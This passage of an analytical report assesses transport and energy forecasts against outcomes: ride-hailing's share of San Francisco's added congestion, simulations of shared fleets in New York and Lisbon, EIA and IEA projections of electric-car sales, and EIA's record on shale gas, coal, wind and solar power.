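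The city had published its own estimate a year earlier, using the same data. SFCTA's *Transportation Network Companies (TNCs) and Congestion* (2018) attributes 47% of the extra mileage, 51% of the extra delay and 55% of the fall in speed to ride-hailing. The accompanying slides, *TNCs & Congestion* (2018), attribute 24% of the extra delay to population growth, 23% to employment and 2% to changes in the road network.

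The two sets of results do not quite match. In the table above, removing ride-hailing from 2016 reduces delay by 26,000 hours, which is 64% of the increase since 2010. The city's report attributes about 25% of all delay in 2016 to ride-hailing, which is also 26,000 hours, but only 51% of the increase.

The likely reason is that there is no single correct way to divide delay among its causes. If two causes each add 10% to the traffic on a road at capacity, then under the textbook curve whichever is counted first accounts for 43% of the extra delay and the other for 57%. Removing ride-hailing from the full traffic of 2016 amounts to counting it last. Its share is therefore better stated as half to two-thirds than as either figure alone. Ride-hailing was the largest single cause by both estimates, but the paper's stronger claim, that it outweighed all the others combined, is barely true on the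 city's figures.

Ride-hailing added only about 5% to mileage but caused a quarter of the delay, because the cars worked where and when the streets were already full. In the district that includes the financial centre, SFCTA attributes almost 75% of the added delay to ride-hailing. The effect was small in the city's western and southern neighbourhoods. Ride-hailing's share of the added delay was highest in the evening, at 69%, and was 43–48% in the rush hours and at midday.

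### How ride-hailing adds traffic

In surveys from several American cities that Erhardt and colleagues cite, 43–61% of ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking or cycling, or would otherwise not have happened. The vehicle positions could not show what San Francisco's riders would otherwise have done, but the regression fits the surveys fairly well. About 20% of ride-hailing cars' mileage in the city was without a passenger, so 100 miles of driving included about 80 with riders. If 39–57% of those rides replaced a car trip of the same length, they replaced 31 to 46 miles of other driving. The regression's estimate of 31 miles is at the bottom of that range.

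The fifth of ride-hailing driving done without passengers all adds to traffic, and that share may be an underestimate. The San Francisco Public Press' *Local Planners Say State Failed to Track Safety Incidents on Uber and Lyft* reports that local planners later analyzed Uber's reports to California regulators and found that almost a third of its vehicle emissions occurred with no passenger aboard. Also, 70% of San Francisco's ride-hailing drivers lived outside the city, and the 2019 study did not track their drive to work.

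Ride-hailing cars also slowed traffic by stopping at the kerb. In the regression, each pickup or drop-off disrupted the kerb lane for an estimated 145 seconds on a major arterial road and 79 seconds on a minor one. The disruption lasts longer than the roughly one minute it takes to get in or out because the queue behind the car needs time to clear. The 2016 New York study had found no evidence of a kerb effect. A model that counts only miles cannot include one.

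In principle ride-hailing could also reduce traffic, by letting households give up their cars or by carrying people to train stations. San Francisco households owned 1.08 cars on average in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016, so there was no sign that they were giving up cars. Rail ridership grew strongly while bus ridership did not, which fits other evidence that ride-hailing brings passengers to trains and competes with buses.

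### The simulations that promised less traffic

Shared rides were supposed to outweigh all of this, and two well-known simulations calculated how few cars a city would need if everyone shared.

Alonso-Mora, Samaranayake and colleagues (2017), in *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment*, used about 3 million taxi rides from New York's public records. Their algorithm lists which requests each car could combine without making anyone wait too long, picks the best overall assignment, and sends idle cars to busy areas. In their simulation, 3,000 four-seat cars could serve 98% of taxi demand with an average wait of under three minutes, compared with the nearly 14,000 taxis New York had. MIT News said in *How ride-sharing can improve traffic, save money, and help the environment* that carpooling apps could cut congestion "by a factor of three". The simulation did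 not support that, because it covered only taxi trips and most cars in New York are not taxis. It also held demand fixed, although cheap shared rides would attract people from the subway.

The other simulation came from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation linked to the OECD. Its *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015) used a travel survey to reconstruct the 1.2 million daily trips within Lisbon, then replaced every car and bus with a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The model assigned each trip a means of travel instead of letting the simulated residents choose. Trips under a kilometre were made on foot or by bicycle, trips well served by the metro went by metro, and the fleet carried the rest. A central dispatcher matched riders, keeping waits to five minutes or less and extra travel time to at most 20%.

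The main result was that shared cars plus the metro could provide nearly the same mobility with 10% of the vehicles. But total driving rose by 6%, partly because the cars also had to carry the former bus passengers. A year later the Forum added minibuses with 8 and 16 seats, and mileage fell by 23–37%. The Forum promised in its media release *New Mobility Solutions for Liveable Cities* (2016) that "congestion disappears".

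Both simulations assumed that everyone would share and that one dispatcher would control every vehicle. When the Forum's researchers relaxed the first assumption, so that the fleet took only half of car travel and private cars kept the rest, total driving rose by 30–90%. The 2015 report therefore already showed that partial adoption, which is what cities got, would make traffic worse. The Forum later described the work as a "what if" scenario in *Transport and Covid-19*. In a subsequent study of Dublin, it treated 20% of people switching as realistic and estimated that this, together with good public transport, would cut cars and buses on the road by 18% (TransportXtra's *A fifth of Dubliners would give up their cars, ITF finds*).

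### How many people shared

Few riders shared, and some who agreed to share still rode alone. *General Characteristics*, part of SFCTA's analysis of the companies' state filings, separates "pooled" trips, whose riders accept a stranger in return for a lower fare, from "matched" trips, in which a second customer joins. Only matched trips save mileage. According to *Calyber*, a teaching case about ride-sharing, Uber reportedly matched only 8% of UberPool riders after the service began in San Francisco. The rest rode alone, at fares that were low at the time.

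Lyft announced in 2018 that it wanted half its rides to be shared by the end of 2020. The planners' analysis of state filings covering September 2019 to August 2020 found that 14% of requests were for pooled rides. The start of the pandemic probably lowered that figure, and the filings are poor data because Lyft reported two totals for completed trips that differed by 81%. New York had a higher rate, but Schaller Consulting's *New York City Rate of Pooled Trips* shows it levelling off at about 25% in early 2018, despite heavy promotion.

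The San Francisco figures allow a rough estimate of how much sharing would have kept ride-hailing from adding traffic. If the surveys are right, every 100 miles of booked rides replaced 39–57 miles of driving in other cars. With a fifth of the driving empty, serving each booking separately takes 125 miles. To cut that to 39–57 miles, the cars would have needed to average two to three separate bookings on board whenever they carried anyone, and more once detours are counted. Viegas (2020), who led the Forum at the time of the studies, reported that even the shared taxis in the Lisbon simulation averaged only 2.0 passengers.

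Schaller Consulting did a fuller analysis using the companies' record from 2014 to 2020. It compared the mileage of ride-hailing trips, accounting for empty driving and actual pooling, with the mileage the same riders would have caused by traveling as they did before. Ride-hailing increased mileage by 97% in Chicago, 114% in New York, 118% in San Francisco and 157% in Boston.

### Weaknesses of the San Francisco estimate

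The largest weakness is that the counterfactual is simulated. Nobody counted the private cars on each street in 2016, so that number comes from SF-CHAMP, which assumes that people with a given income, job and home traveled as similar people did in 2010. If people had started to drive more for some unrelated reason, the regression could attribute the extra traffic to ride-hailing.

The design limits this risk. An error that overstated or understated background growth evenly would show up in the first coefficient, which was close to 1. Another cause could distort the ride-hailing estimate only if it were new since 2010 and concentrated on the same blocks at the same hours as Uber and Lyft cars.

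In 2018 Uber objected that the city's report ignored growth in tourism and freight deliveries, and Lyft called the report "flawed", KQED reported. Tourism is too small to matter much. Visitors made 4.5% of trips within the city in 2010, and the number of visitors grew by 22%, which adds about 1% to all trips. Many visitors also walk or take transit.

Freight is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. SF-CHAMP adds trucks as employment grows but cannot represent the move to online shopping, and the researchers had no data on commercial vehicles to fill the gap. Delivery vans also stop at the kerb on busy streets, so they may have caused some of the delay that the regression attributes to pickups. But they mostly work in the daytime, so they probably don't explain much of the fall in evening and overnight speeds, from about 26 to 22 mph. The ride-hailing companies' trip records could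 have helped settle the question, but Lyft told PBS NewsHour that sharing data with researchers was a security risk.

The estimate is also more reliable for the city as a whole than for any one street. The regression explains only about 30% of the variation in how congestion changed between the two years, and Erhardt and colleagues warn against using its traffic curves for specific locations. Their warning applies to some of the city's more striking findings, such as SFCTA's estimate that ride-hailing accounted for 80% of the added delay on one block of Bryant Street.

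San Francisco is dense and has good transit, so riders there had more bus and walking trips to give up than people in most American cities. The result may therefore not extend to all of them. *Uber and Lyft admit they cause more city-center congestion than predicted* (Lovejoy, 2019) describes a study the two companies commissioned. It found that ride-hailing's share of driving ranged from 1.1% in the Seattle region to 2.7% in the San Francisco region and was far higher in city centres, so a large effect downtown is compatible with a small one across a region. Mangrum and Molnar, who used no travel model, also estimated that ride-hailing was the main cause of the slowdown in Midtown Manhattan.

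The main contrary result comes from a 2016 conference paper by Li, Hong and Zhang, who found that congestion fell in American urban areas after Uber arrived. Their data ended in 2014, before most of the growth, and recorded only whether Uber operated in an area, so a city with a handful of drivers counted the same as one with thousands. They also used yearly averages for whole metropolitan areas, which would hide a slowdown confined to the centre. Their result is weak evidence about San Francisco in 2016, though it leaves open whether ride-hailing helped in places where it had fewer transit riders to draw away.

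### Ride-hailing and robotaxis in current official models

Like Washington's planners, those in south-east Florida and Sacramento have added ride-hailing to their models. *Future mobility support*, a guide to the official model for south-east Florida, describes two options, riding alone and sharing. For the update that Sacramento's planners commissioned, Bradley and Dhakar (2022), in *Report on the re-estimation and calibration of the SACSIM DAYSIM models*, re-estimated the equations from a 2018 travel survey and added the empty trips drivers make between passengers. SFCTA's public description of SF-CHAMP mentions neither ride-hailing nor robotaxis (self-driving taxis).

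Some official models also include robotaxis, mostly in Texas. A University of Texas at Austin report documents changes to the Dallas–Fort Worth model to cover ride-hailing and self-driving cars. *User's Guide for SAM AV Module* (Kockelman, Vellimana and Paithankar, 2023) describes an add-on to the Texas statewide model for private self-driving cars, shared ones and trucks. In California, Caltrans, the state transport department, has published research that links the Bay Area's regional model to a traffic simulator to test cheap automated taxis.

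Adding a mode to a travel model does not make the forecasts for that mode reliable. Sacramento's modellers could fit their ride-hailing equations to a survey of people who already used the apps, but for robotaxis, modellers have to assume the fare, the waiting time, the share of empty driving and how many riders will come from transit. In San Francisco, whether ride-hailing added or removed traffic depended on the share of empty driving and how many riders came from transit.

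## Electric cars: forecasts that missed in both directions

EIA's model has long included electric cars, whereas San Francisco's model left out ride-hailing. EIA's errors came mainly from analysts' assumptions about batteries, the cars on sale and the law.

People bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars sold worldwide, according to *Global EV Outlook 2026* (Alšauskas, Andrean and colleagues, 2026), the annual review by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The share was nearly 55% in China, 28% in Europe and just under 10% in the United States. "Electric" here covers battery electric cars, which run only on a battery, and plug-in hybrids, which also have an engine. Most official forecasts made before 2023 put the 2025 share too low. The newest official baseline for the United States is probably far too high, because it includes a rule that the government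 is undoing.

### How the model forecasts car sales

The transport module of EIA's National Energy Modeling System divides new cars and light trucks into 16 size classes. Within each class it calculates the market share of petrol cars, hybrids, electric cars and other types. EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) lists what the simulated buyers weigh up:

- price, fuel cost and maintenance cost
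- driving range, refuelling at home and the number of public stations
- the number of makes and models on sale
- power relative to weight, and luggage space

The model combines these in a "nested multinomial logit". In its simple form, each type of car gets a score, and the scores determine the shares:

score = (weight × price) + (weight × fuel cost) + (weight × range) + …

share of one type = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all types

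The weights represent how much buyers value each attribute, so the weight on price is negative. "Nested" means that the model handles the choice between electric and petrol separately from the choice among similar cars, such as electric cars with 200 and 300 miles of range. A new electric car therefore takes more sales from other electric cars than from petrol cars.

This equation is very sensitive to its inputs when a technology is new. Suppose buyers choose between one petrol car and one electric car. If the electric car's score is 4.6 points lower, it gets 1% of sales. Raising its score one point at a time increases that share to 2.7%, 6.9%, 17% and 35%. While the share is small, each point almost triples sales, so a modest mistake about price or range can make the forecast wrong by a factor of three.

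EIA's analysts derive the weights from assumptions about how much buyers value each attribute relative to price. They then adjust the model to match actual sales in the first projection year (2025 in the latest outlook).

In a separate step, the simulated carmakers add fuel-saving technology to meet emission standards. If the new cars still fail to comply, the model raises sales of plug-in hybrids and battery cars until the market as a whole complies. *The Outlook for Transportation Fuel Prices and Transportation Energy Use* (Staub, 2017), by an EIA director, describes an earlier version that made three attempts at compliance before forcing in alternative vehicles. Carmakers first added technologies that paid for themselves, then faced fines, and then cut horsepower. Projected electric sales can therefore exceed what the simulated buyers would have chosen.

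The IEA's main projection, the Stated Policies Scenario, depends even more directly on policy. It includes existing policies, targets that governments have legislated or announced, and the expected effects of industry plans, according to *Prospects for electric vehicle deployment*, part of the agency's 2021 outlook.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Early American outlooks projected that electric cars would be a very small share of sales. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* projected 3% in 2035. EIA's *AEO2014 Early Release Overview* projected about 1% each for plug-in hybrids and battery cars in 2040.

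EIA then raised its figures quickly. Its *California program encourages adoption of zero-emissions vehicles* (2016) gives 6% of sales in 2025, assuming that carmakers would comply with California's sales requirements in all ten states that had adopted them. The 2017 outlook gave 8%, or about 1.4 million vehicles, nearly ten times the number in the 2014 outlook, according to *Electric car sales predictions are all over the map*, an opinion article in The Hill by Dan Cohan of Rice University. Klein, a fuels consultant, reports about 7% for 2025 in the 2018 outlook. By 2023 the outlook ran to 2050, for which EIA's *Incentives and lower costs drive electric vehicle adoption* (2023) gives a range of 13–29%.

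Electric cars' actual share of American car sales in 2025 was 9.1%, and battery cars accounted for 7.5 points of that, according to EIA's *Electric vehicle sales fell as hybrid vehicle sales continued to rise* (2026). API, the American oil industry's trade body, counts 1.24 million battery cars sold that year, which implies about 1.5 million electric cars in total. The electric share was 7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to EIA's *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower* (2026).

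In 2021, the IEA projected that electric vehicles would make up 10% of global light vehicle sales in 2025. *Electric cars are the new solar* (2023), a Sustainability by Numbers newsletter article, gives 15% for the IEA's 2022 edition and about 23% for its 2023 edition. The IEA said only "over 20%" in 2023, and the 23% is the writer's estimate based on the IEA's 2030 figure.

| Forecast | Area and target year | Forecast | Outcome so far | Outcome ÷ forecast |
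|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA 2014 | US, 2040 | 2% | 9.1% in 2025 | 4.6, 15 years early |
| EIA 2016 | US, 2025 | 6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |
| EIA 2017 | US, 2025 | 8% | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| EIA 2018 | US, 2025 | 7% | 9.1% | 1.3 |
| EIA 2023 | US, 2050 | 13–29% | 7% in spring 2026 | not due |
| EIA 2026, with the 2024 emission rule | US, 2032 | 53% | 7% in spring 2026 | not due |
| EIA 2026, without the rule | US, 2050 | 20% | 7% in spring 2026 | not due |
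| IEA 2021 | World, 2025 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| IEA 2022 | World, 2025 | 15% | 25% | 1.7 |
| IEA 2023 | World, 2025 | about 23% | 25% | 1.1 |
| IEA 2026 | World, 2026 | 28% | 3.9 million cars in the first quarter | not due |
| Chinese target reported in 2017 | China, 2025 | 3 million a year | about 13–14 million | over 4 |

China's figure was a government target, not a forecast. The outcome is an estimate from the IEA's 2026 figures. Chinese factories made nearly three-quarters of the world's 22 million electric cars in 2025 and exported over 2.5 million of them.

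The IEA's 2021 projection missed by less in the number of electric cars sold than in their share of the market. The agency projected 13 million electric sales in 2025, and actual sales were about 1.5 times that, while the actual share was about 2.5 times the projected one. The projected figures imply a total market of about 130 million light vehicles, whereas the outcome implies about 80 million cars. Part of the difference is because the projection included vans, but the IEA also seems to have expected a much larger car market.

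The IEA's 2021 regional projections erred in both directions. The agency projected that in 2030 electric cars would make up 35% of sales in China, almost 40% in Europe and about 15% in the United States. It placed China behind Europe because Chinese fuel-economy rules were less strict. By 2025, the share in China was already 20 percentage points above the 2030 projection. Europe is roughly on course to match its projection, while the United States is moving away from its own.

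A straight-line projection would have beaten the IEA's 2022 edition. Electric cars' share of world sales rose from 4% in 2020 to 9% in 2021. Adding five points a year gives 29% in 2025, 4 points too high, while the IEA's 15% was 10 points too low. By the earlier skill formula, the edition scores −1.5. But the result depends on the choice of benchmark. The share had also more than doubled in a year, and doubling it every year would have given 144% in 2025. The 2023 edition beat the straight-line projection, which again gives 29%, with a skill of about 0.5.

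The IEA's forecast of 23 million sales in 2026 looks hard to reach. World sales in the first quarter were 8% lower than a year before, after policy changes in China and the United States. Sales in the other nine months would have to be about 15–20% higher than in the same months of 2025. The agency expected high oil prices, caused by the conflict in the Middle East, to help sales.

### Reviews of forecasts that were too low and too high

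The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, collected 35 forecasts of American electric car sales, dated from 2019 to early 2023, from 13 sources including EIA, the IEA, consultancies and banks. EDF reported in *Electric vehicle sales are going further, faster than experts predicted* (2024) that actual sales in 2023 exceeded more than 85% of the forecasts and were often more than twice as high.

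Some forecasters had not published a figure for 2023, so EDF estimated one by drawing a straight line between the years they had covered. Because sales of a new technology usually accelerate, a straight line tends to overstate sales in the years between, which makes a low forecast look more accurate. Among forecasts with a published 2023 figure, 95% were too low.

The result is sound for 2023, but the same comparison for 2025 would probably find fewer forecasts that were too low. Sales in 2023 were over 50% higher than a year earlier and made up 9.1% of the market. The share in 2025 was also 9.1%, while the forecast figures kept rising. The 35 forecasts are also not fully independent, since several organisations appear more than once and many of them used similar battery prices.

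*Wayward EV Sales Forecasts* (McKerracher, 2025) reviews electric car forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. McKerracher heads clean transport research at BloombergNEF, which sells its own electric car forecasts. The most extreme underestimate came from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, which in 2015 expected 4.7 million battery cars on the world's roads in 2040. The actual number passed that at the start of 2020.

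The high forecasts came from investors and enthusiasts. Ark Invest, an investment firm, predicted in 2015 that sales of battery cars would reach 17 million in 2022, but actual sales were under 8 million. The news site CleanTechnica published a cautious scenario of 34 million electric sales in 2025 and an optimistic one of 46 million, while the expected outcome was about 22 million. Tony Seba, a writer at the think tank RethinkX, predicted that every new vehicle sold in 2025 would be electric.

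McKerracher concluded that forecasters should revisit old forecasts, distrust early growth rates and often discard the extremes. Discarding the extremes favors McKerracher's own company, whose forecasts lie between them. Official forecasts were not always more accurate than those of enthusiasts. The IEA's forecast of 13 million was too low by a factor of at least 1.5, and CleanTechnica's cautious scenario was too high by about the same factor.

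### Battery costs

The battery is the main reason electric cars cost more than petrol cars, and EIA expected its cost to fall slowly. According to The Hill's article, EIA forecast in its 2016 outlook that a long-range electric compact car would cost $45,800 in 2025. A year later it cut the forecast to $35,200. Chevrolet was already selling the Bolt, with a range of 238 miles, for under $38,000, yet EIA did not expect prices to fall to about $30,000 until after 2050.

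Staub's slides help explain the caution. EIA took its starting battery costs from published studies and set the learning curve so that future costs roughly matched the studies' projections. If those projections were too pessimistic, EIA's were too.

In the current version, the manufacturing cost of a battery pack falls by 16.5% each time cumulative world production doubles, while the cost of its minerals stays constant. For future sales of electric cars outside the United States, EIA uses its own 2023 international outlook. If that outlook underestimates Chinese sales, the model will overestimate American battery costs. Assuming half the true cumulative production would make the manufacturing cost 20% too high.

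McKerracher found that battery prices fell faster than BloombergNEF had expected, but that US adoption of electric cars outside California was generally slower than expected. Buyers wanted more power and at least 300 miles of range, which requires a large battery, particularly in a pickup truck. EIA's 2023 outlook partly reflects this problem, projecting that most electric cars with a range under 150 miles will match petrol cars on price by 2029, but that those with more than 250 miles never quite will.

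### New models and Chinese carmakers

A vehicle-choice model can simulate sales only of the cars that analysts include. In 2017, EIA's model had two battery cars, with ranges of about 90 and 200 miles. Staub listed longer ranges as a possible update, and the 2018 outlook included a 300-mile car. The 2014 outlook projected that plug-in hybrids would outsell battery cars well into the 2030s, but in 2025 Americans bought more than four battery cars for every plug-in hybrid.

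The forecasts for China were wrong because they assumed that demand depended on policy. McKerracher reports that BloombergNEF's early outlooks expected government support to drive Chinese sales until 2025, but that ordinary consumer demand took over around 2022. The IEA's 2021 scenario was based on policies and targets, so it could easily miss growth beyond them.

Chinese carmakers then turned to exports, which doubled in 2025 as competition at home cut their profit margins. Imports from China made up 55% of electric car sales outside Europe and the United States that year, up from less than 5% five years before, according to Alšauskas and colleagues. The IEA's 2021 outlook had projected an average electric share of 5% in 2030 for a broad group of other countries, partly because many had no targets or subsidies. In Southeast Asia the share was already nearly 20% in 2025. Chinese brands sold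 more than half of the electric cars there, and a Vietnamese company sold a third. Some governments in the region also offered tax incentives.

The effects of car model availability and price are hard to separate here because the new Chinese cars were also cheap. Rerunning an old simulation with the true inputs would help, and outsiders could do this for recent outlooks because EIA now publishes its simulation code.

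### The end of the American tax credit

Policy can change sales faster than batteries or new models can. European emission limits tighten roughly every five years. Electric car sales there jumped in 2020 and 2021 as limits tightened, grew more slowly from 2022 to 2024, and rose by more than 30% in 2025 after limits tightened again. McKerracher notes that forecasts that extended the first jump were far too high.

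In the United States, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered buyers of qualifying electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. EIA's 2023 outlook included the credit as current law. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 ended it early, on 30 September. Battery cars reached a record 12% of sales that month as buyers hurried to claim it, then fell below 6% in each remaining month of the year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, counted about 257,000 fewer electric car sales in the fourth quarter than in the third.

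Much of that fall came from people buying in September instead of later. The battery share fell from 7% in the first half of 2025 to 6% in the first half of 2026, a comparison that avoids most of the rush. This drop may understate the effect of the credit, because high petrol prices in 2026 made electric cars more attractive.

The credit also explains part of the apparent success of EIA's 2017 outlook. *Projecting light-duty electric vehicle sales in the National Energy Modeling System* (Lynes, 2017) shows that EIA assumed the credit would phase out for each manufacturer after 200,000 cars. Congress removed that limit in 2022, a change EIA could not have included, and the more generous credit raised sales in 2025. The outlook may therefore have been too optimistic about how many electric cars people would buy without the credit.

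EIA's assumption that laws won't change made its renewable power forecasts too low, and it may make its electric car forecasts too high because Congress ended a credit early. The assumption is a convenient way to define a baseline, but it doesn't consistently make forecasts too high or too low.

### Emission rules and the 2026 outlook

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits greenhouse gas emissions from new cars in the United States, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets their fuel-economy standards. In 2024 the EPA tightened its limits for model years 2027 to 2032.

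In its 2026 outlook, EIA stopped enforcing the fuel-economy standards in its model because the 2025 law had removed the fines for breaking them, although the standards remained in force. It kept EPA's limits because they were still law in December 2025, the cut-off date. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group critical of the rules, points out that the Trump administration was by then changing both sets of rules.

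In the resulting baseline, electric cars make up about 53% of sales in 2032. Their share was 7% in spring 2026, so it would have to rise by nearly 8 percentage points a year. In 2023, when American electric car sales grew by more than half, their share rose by only about 2 or 3 points. Most of the projected growth comes from the compliance step, which adds electric cars until the market meets the limits, so the 53% mainly reflects what the rule would require.

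EIA also ran an Alternative Transportation case without either agency's standards for model years 2027 and later. Its analysts adjusted carmakers' product plans and the expected number of chargers to fit. They compared the two runs for 2050:

| In 2050 | With EPA's 2024 limits | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cars as a share of light vehicles on the road | 46% | 18% |
| Oil product use | baseline | 3 million barrels a day higher |
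| Electricity sales | baseline | 9% lower |
| Exports of liquefied natural gas | baseline | 21% higher |

The alternative case also drops the newest truck standards, which accounts for some of the difference in oil and electricity. Natural gas exports rise because having fewer electric vehicles leaves more gas to export, and because higher oil demand raises the price foreign buyers pay for it.

Publishing both runs is an improvement on a single current-law figure, because readers can see how much of the projection depends on one rule. But EIA warns that the alternative assumptions are not a judgement about how likely the law is to change. The spread of results is a misleading guide to probability, because nine of the eleven runs keep EPA's limits. In those nine, battery cars make up 40–46% of vehicles on the road in 2050, and no run gives a figure between 18% and 40%.

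None of the ten side cases in the 2026 outlook changes the cost of car batteries, though EIA ran such a case in 2012. The outlook therefore shows the effect of policy but does not directly test an input that earlier outlooks got wrong.

### From car sales to oil and electricity

Governments care about electric cars partly because of their effect on oil imports and power grids. The effect on oil depends on three quantities:

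oil displaced = electric vehicles × distance each one drives × fuel per mile of the vehicle it replaced

The IEA assumes that without electric cars, every vehicle would have a combustion engine. An electric car saves much less oil if its American buyer would otherwise have chosen a hybrid, a type that reached 16% of sales in spring 2026. Plug-in hybrids add another uncertainty, which is how much of their distance they cover on electricity. In 2017 EIA assumed 58% for a plug-in hybrid with 40 miles of electric range, and that all types of car would be driven equally far.

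In 2021 the IEA projected that electric vehicles would displace over 2 million barrels of oil a day in 2030. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* estimates that they displaced 1.7 million barrels a day in 2025 and projects about 5 million for 2030. If the new projection is right, the 2021 one was too low by a factor of about 2.5.

Nobody appears to have scored that oil projection, whose target year has not arrived, and scoring it will be difficult. The 2021 outlook also projected that electric vehicles would use 525 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2030. They used about 250 TWh in 2025. Dividing the oil displaced by the electricity used gives about 1.4 million barrels per TWh in the 2021 projection and 2.5 million in the 2025 estimate. The mix of vehicle types changed between the two editions, and the IEA may also have changed its assumptions about the vehicles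 they replaced. An evaluator would have to recalculate both figures with one method before attributing the whole gap to car sales.

An American electricity forecast is easier to check because its target year has passed. In 2016 EIA projected that by 2025 electric vehicles would make up about 2% of light vehicles on the road and use about half a percent of the country's electricity. EIA counted 2% in 2024, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) reported 2.54% in early 2026. The latter share is about 7 million of the country's roughly 290 million light vehicles. If each uses 3,000–3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the total is about 21–25 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.5–0.6% of American electricity consumption.

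This rough check suggests that EIA's system-wide forecast was good, although actual electric car sales in 2025 were 1.5 times the forecast. Cars stay on the road for many years, so an error in one year's sales changes the total fleet slowly. The fleet also includes cars from earlier years, when sales were low. EIA's retrospective compares projected and actual electricity sales for the whole country, and an error in a component this small would not show up there.

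## Solar power and shale gas in the official energy outlooks

EIA's errors about gas, coal, wind and solar plants are large enough to show up in its national totals, unlike its errors about electric cars. Because these power plants compete for the same customers, EIA overestimated coal power when it underestimated gas, wind and solar power.

### EIA's review of its own outlooks

In March 2026 EIA published its latest comparison of past outlooks with what happened. Earlier reviews covered only the reference case, but this one also covers most side cases since 2005.

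Total American energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, though successive EIA outlooks projected growth. EIA attributes the difference to efficiency rules adopted after the projections, weak economic growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, and a shift towards industries that use less energy. Coal use fell faster than in the reference case and most side cases, because cheap gas replaced it in the 2010s and environmental rules hastened plant closures in the 2020s. Gas, oil, wind and solar grew faster than EIA had projected, while nuclear output stayed close to the projections.

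The 2026 review offers charts and a data file but no average errors. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) does give them, along with each edition's figures. These are the reference-case projections for 2021 from four editions:

| Quantity in 2021 | 2007 edition | 2010 edition | 2015 edition | 2018 edition | Actual | Actual ÷ 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power (TWh) | 3.5 | 19 | 52 | 159 | 164 | 47 |
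| Wind power (TWh) | 51 | 199 | 232 | 384 | 380 | 7.4 |
| Gas-fired power (TWh) | 1,053 | 762 | 1,116 | 1,379 | 1,575 | 1.5 |
| Coal-fired power (TWh) | 2,554 | 2,117 | 1,714 | 1,158 | 899 | 0.35 |
| Nuclear power (TWh) | 886 | 885 | 807 | 761 | 778 | 0.88 |
| Gas production (trillion cubic feet) | 20.9 | 19.9 | 29.2 | 33.1 | 34.1 | 1.6 |
| Total energy use (quadrillion British thermal units) | 118.9 | 105.2 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 97.3 | 0.82 |

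EIA's averages make these errors hard to compare. EIA divides each error by the actual outcome, so the percentage error can't exceed 100% for an underestimate but can for an overestimate. Its mean absolute error for editions since 2007 is similar for solar power (46%) and coal power (49%), although the 2007 edition was wrong by a factor of 47 for solar and less than 3 for coal. Percentage errors also become very large when the outcome is close to zero. The average error for net petroleum imports is 488% because actual net imports came close to zero as the United States went from net importer to net exporter.

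EIA points out that solar's percentage errors are large partly because solar plants generated little power, which is a fair point for the early years. For the power system as a whole, the largest error was in coal, which the 2007 edition overestimated by 1,655 TWh for 2021. According to the review's tables, electricity sales were 785 TWh lower than projected, which accounts for nearly half of that error. Gas plants generated 522 TWh more than projected, and wind and solar together generated 489 TWh more. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants generated about 155 TWh less than projected, which partly offset these differences. A perfect solar forecast would have removed only a tenth of the coal error.

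EIA's 2007 projection of total energy use in 2021 was also too high, by 22%. Assuming that use would stay at its 2005 level would have given a figure only 3% too high. But EIA's 1994 projection for 2010 was more accurate than assuming no change. It was 7% too high, while the 1993 level was 10% too low. EIA's average error for total energy use is 9%, but 81% of its projections were too high, so much of that error is bias.

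### Shale gas and the high-supply case

Shale is a dense rock that holds gas in pores too small for the gas to flow into an ordinary well. To extract the gas, drillers turn the well sideways through the rock and crack the rock with high-pressure fluid (hydraulic fracturing). From about 2008, longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates cut costs and raised output by more than EIA's model assumed.

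In 2009 EIA projected that the United States would produce 19.6 trillion cubic feet of gas in 2020, but it actually produced 33.5 trillion. EIA's 2001 projection for 2020 was much closer, at 29.0 trillion, but this was probably luck, because production was already falling short of that projection by 2005. EIA then lowered its projections to fit the lower production, just before the technology changed. Every edition of its outlook from 2009 to 2015 underestimated production in 2021.

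The same mistake affected the projections of trade and prices. The 2005 edition projected net imports of 8.1 trillion cubic feet in 2021, but by then the country was a net exporter. The 2009 edition projected that gas for power plants would cost $8.34 per million British thermal units in 2019, almost three times the actual $2.88. The high gas price made coal plants look cheaper than gas plants in the model, which helps explain the coal error. It should also have made wind and solar more attractive, so with the right gas price the model would probably have projected even less renewable power than it did.

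In some years, gas production exceeded even EIA's High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumes more gas in the ground and faster technological progress. The oil projections were slightly better. EIA found that outcomes for oil generally fell between its high- and low-supply cases, though even the projections with faster progress underestimated production growth.

A planner who treated the top of the published range as an upper limit would therefore have been wrong about gas. EIA bases its side cases on inputs that are both uncertain and influential, but before 2008 its analysts had never seen gains as fast as those in shale.

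Gas production also rose because wells became more productive at the same time as coal plants closed faster than EIA had assumed and foreign demand for American gas grew. A case that changed only supply could not include the combined effect. For coal, many of the High Economic Growth cases widened the published range in the wrong direction, because faster growth raised projected demand and put these cases even further from the outcome than the reference case.

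### Wind, solar and the expiring tax credits

EIA attributes its underestimates of renewable energy to falling costs, more productive wind and solar farms, state rules requiring renewable power, and repeated extensions of federal tax credits. The 2010 edition of its outlook helps separate the effect of the tax credits from those of the other causes.

Under the law in 2010, the tax credit for wind power ran until the end of 2012, and the 30% credit for solar was due to fall to 10% after 2016. In EIA's projections, growth almost stopped when the subsidy ended or shrank. Wind power was projected to rise from 73 TWh in 2009 to 197 TWh in 2013, then stay between 197 and 199 TWh until 2021. Solar power was projected to reach 18.0 TWh in 2016 and add only 0.7 TWh more by 2021.

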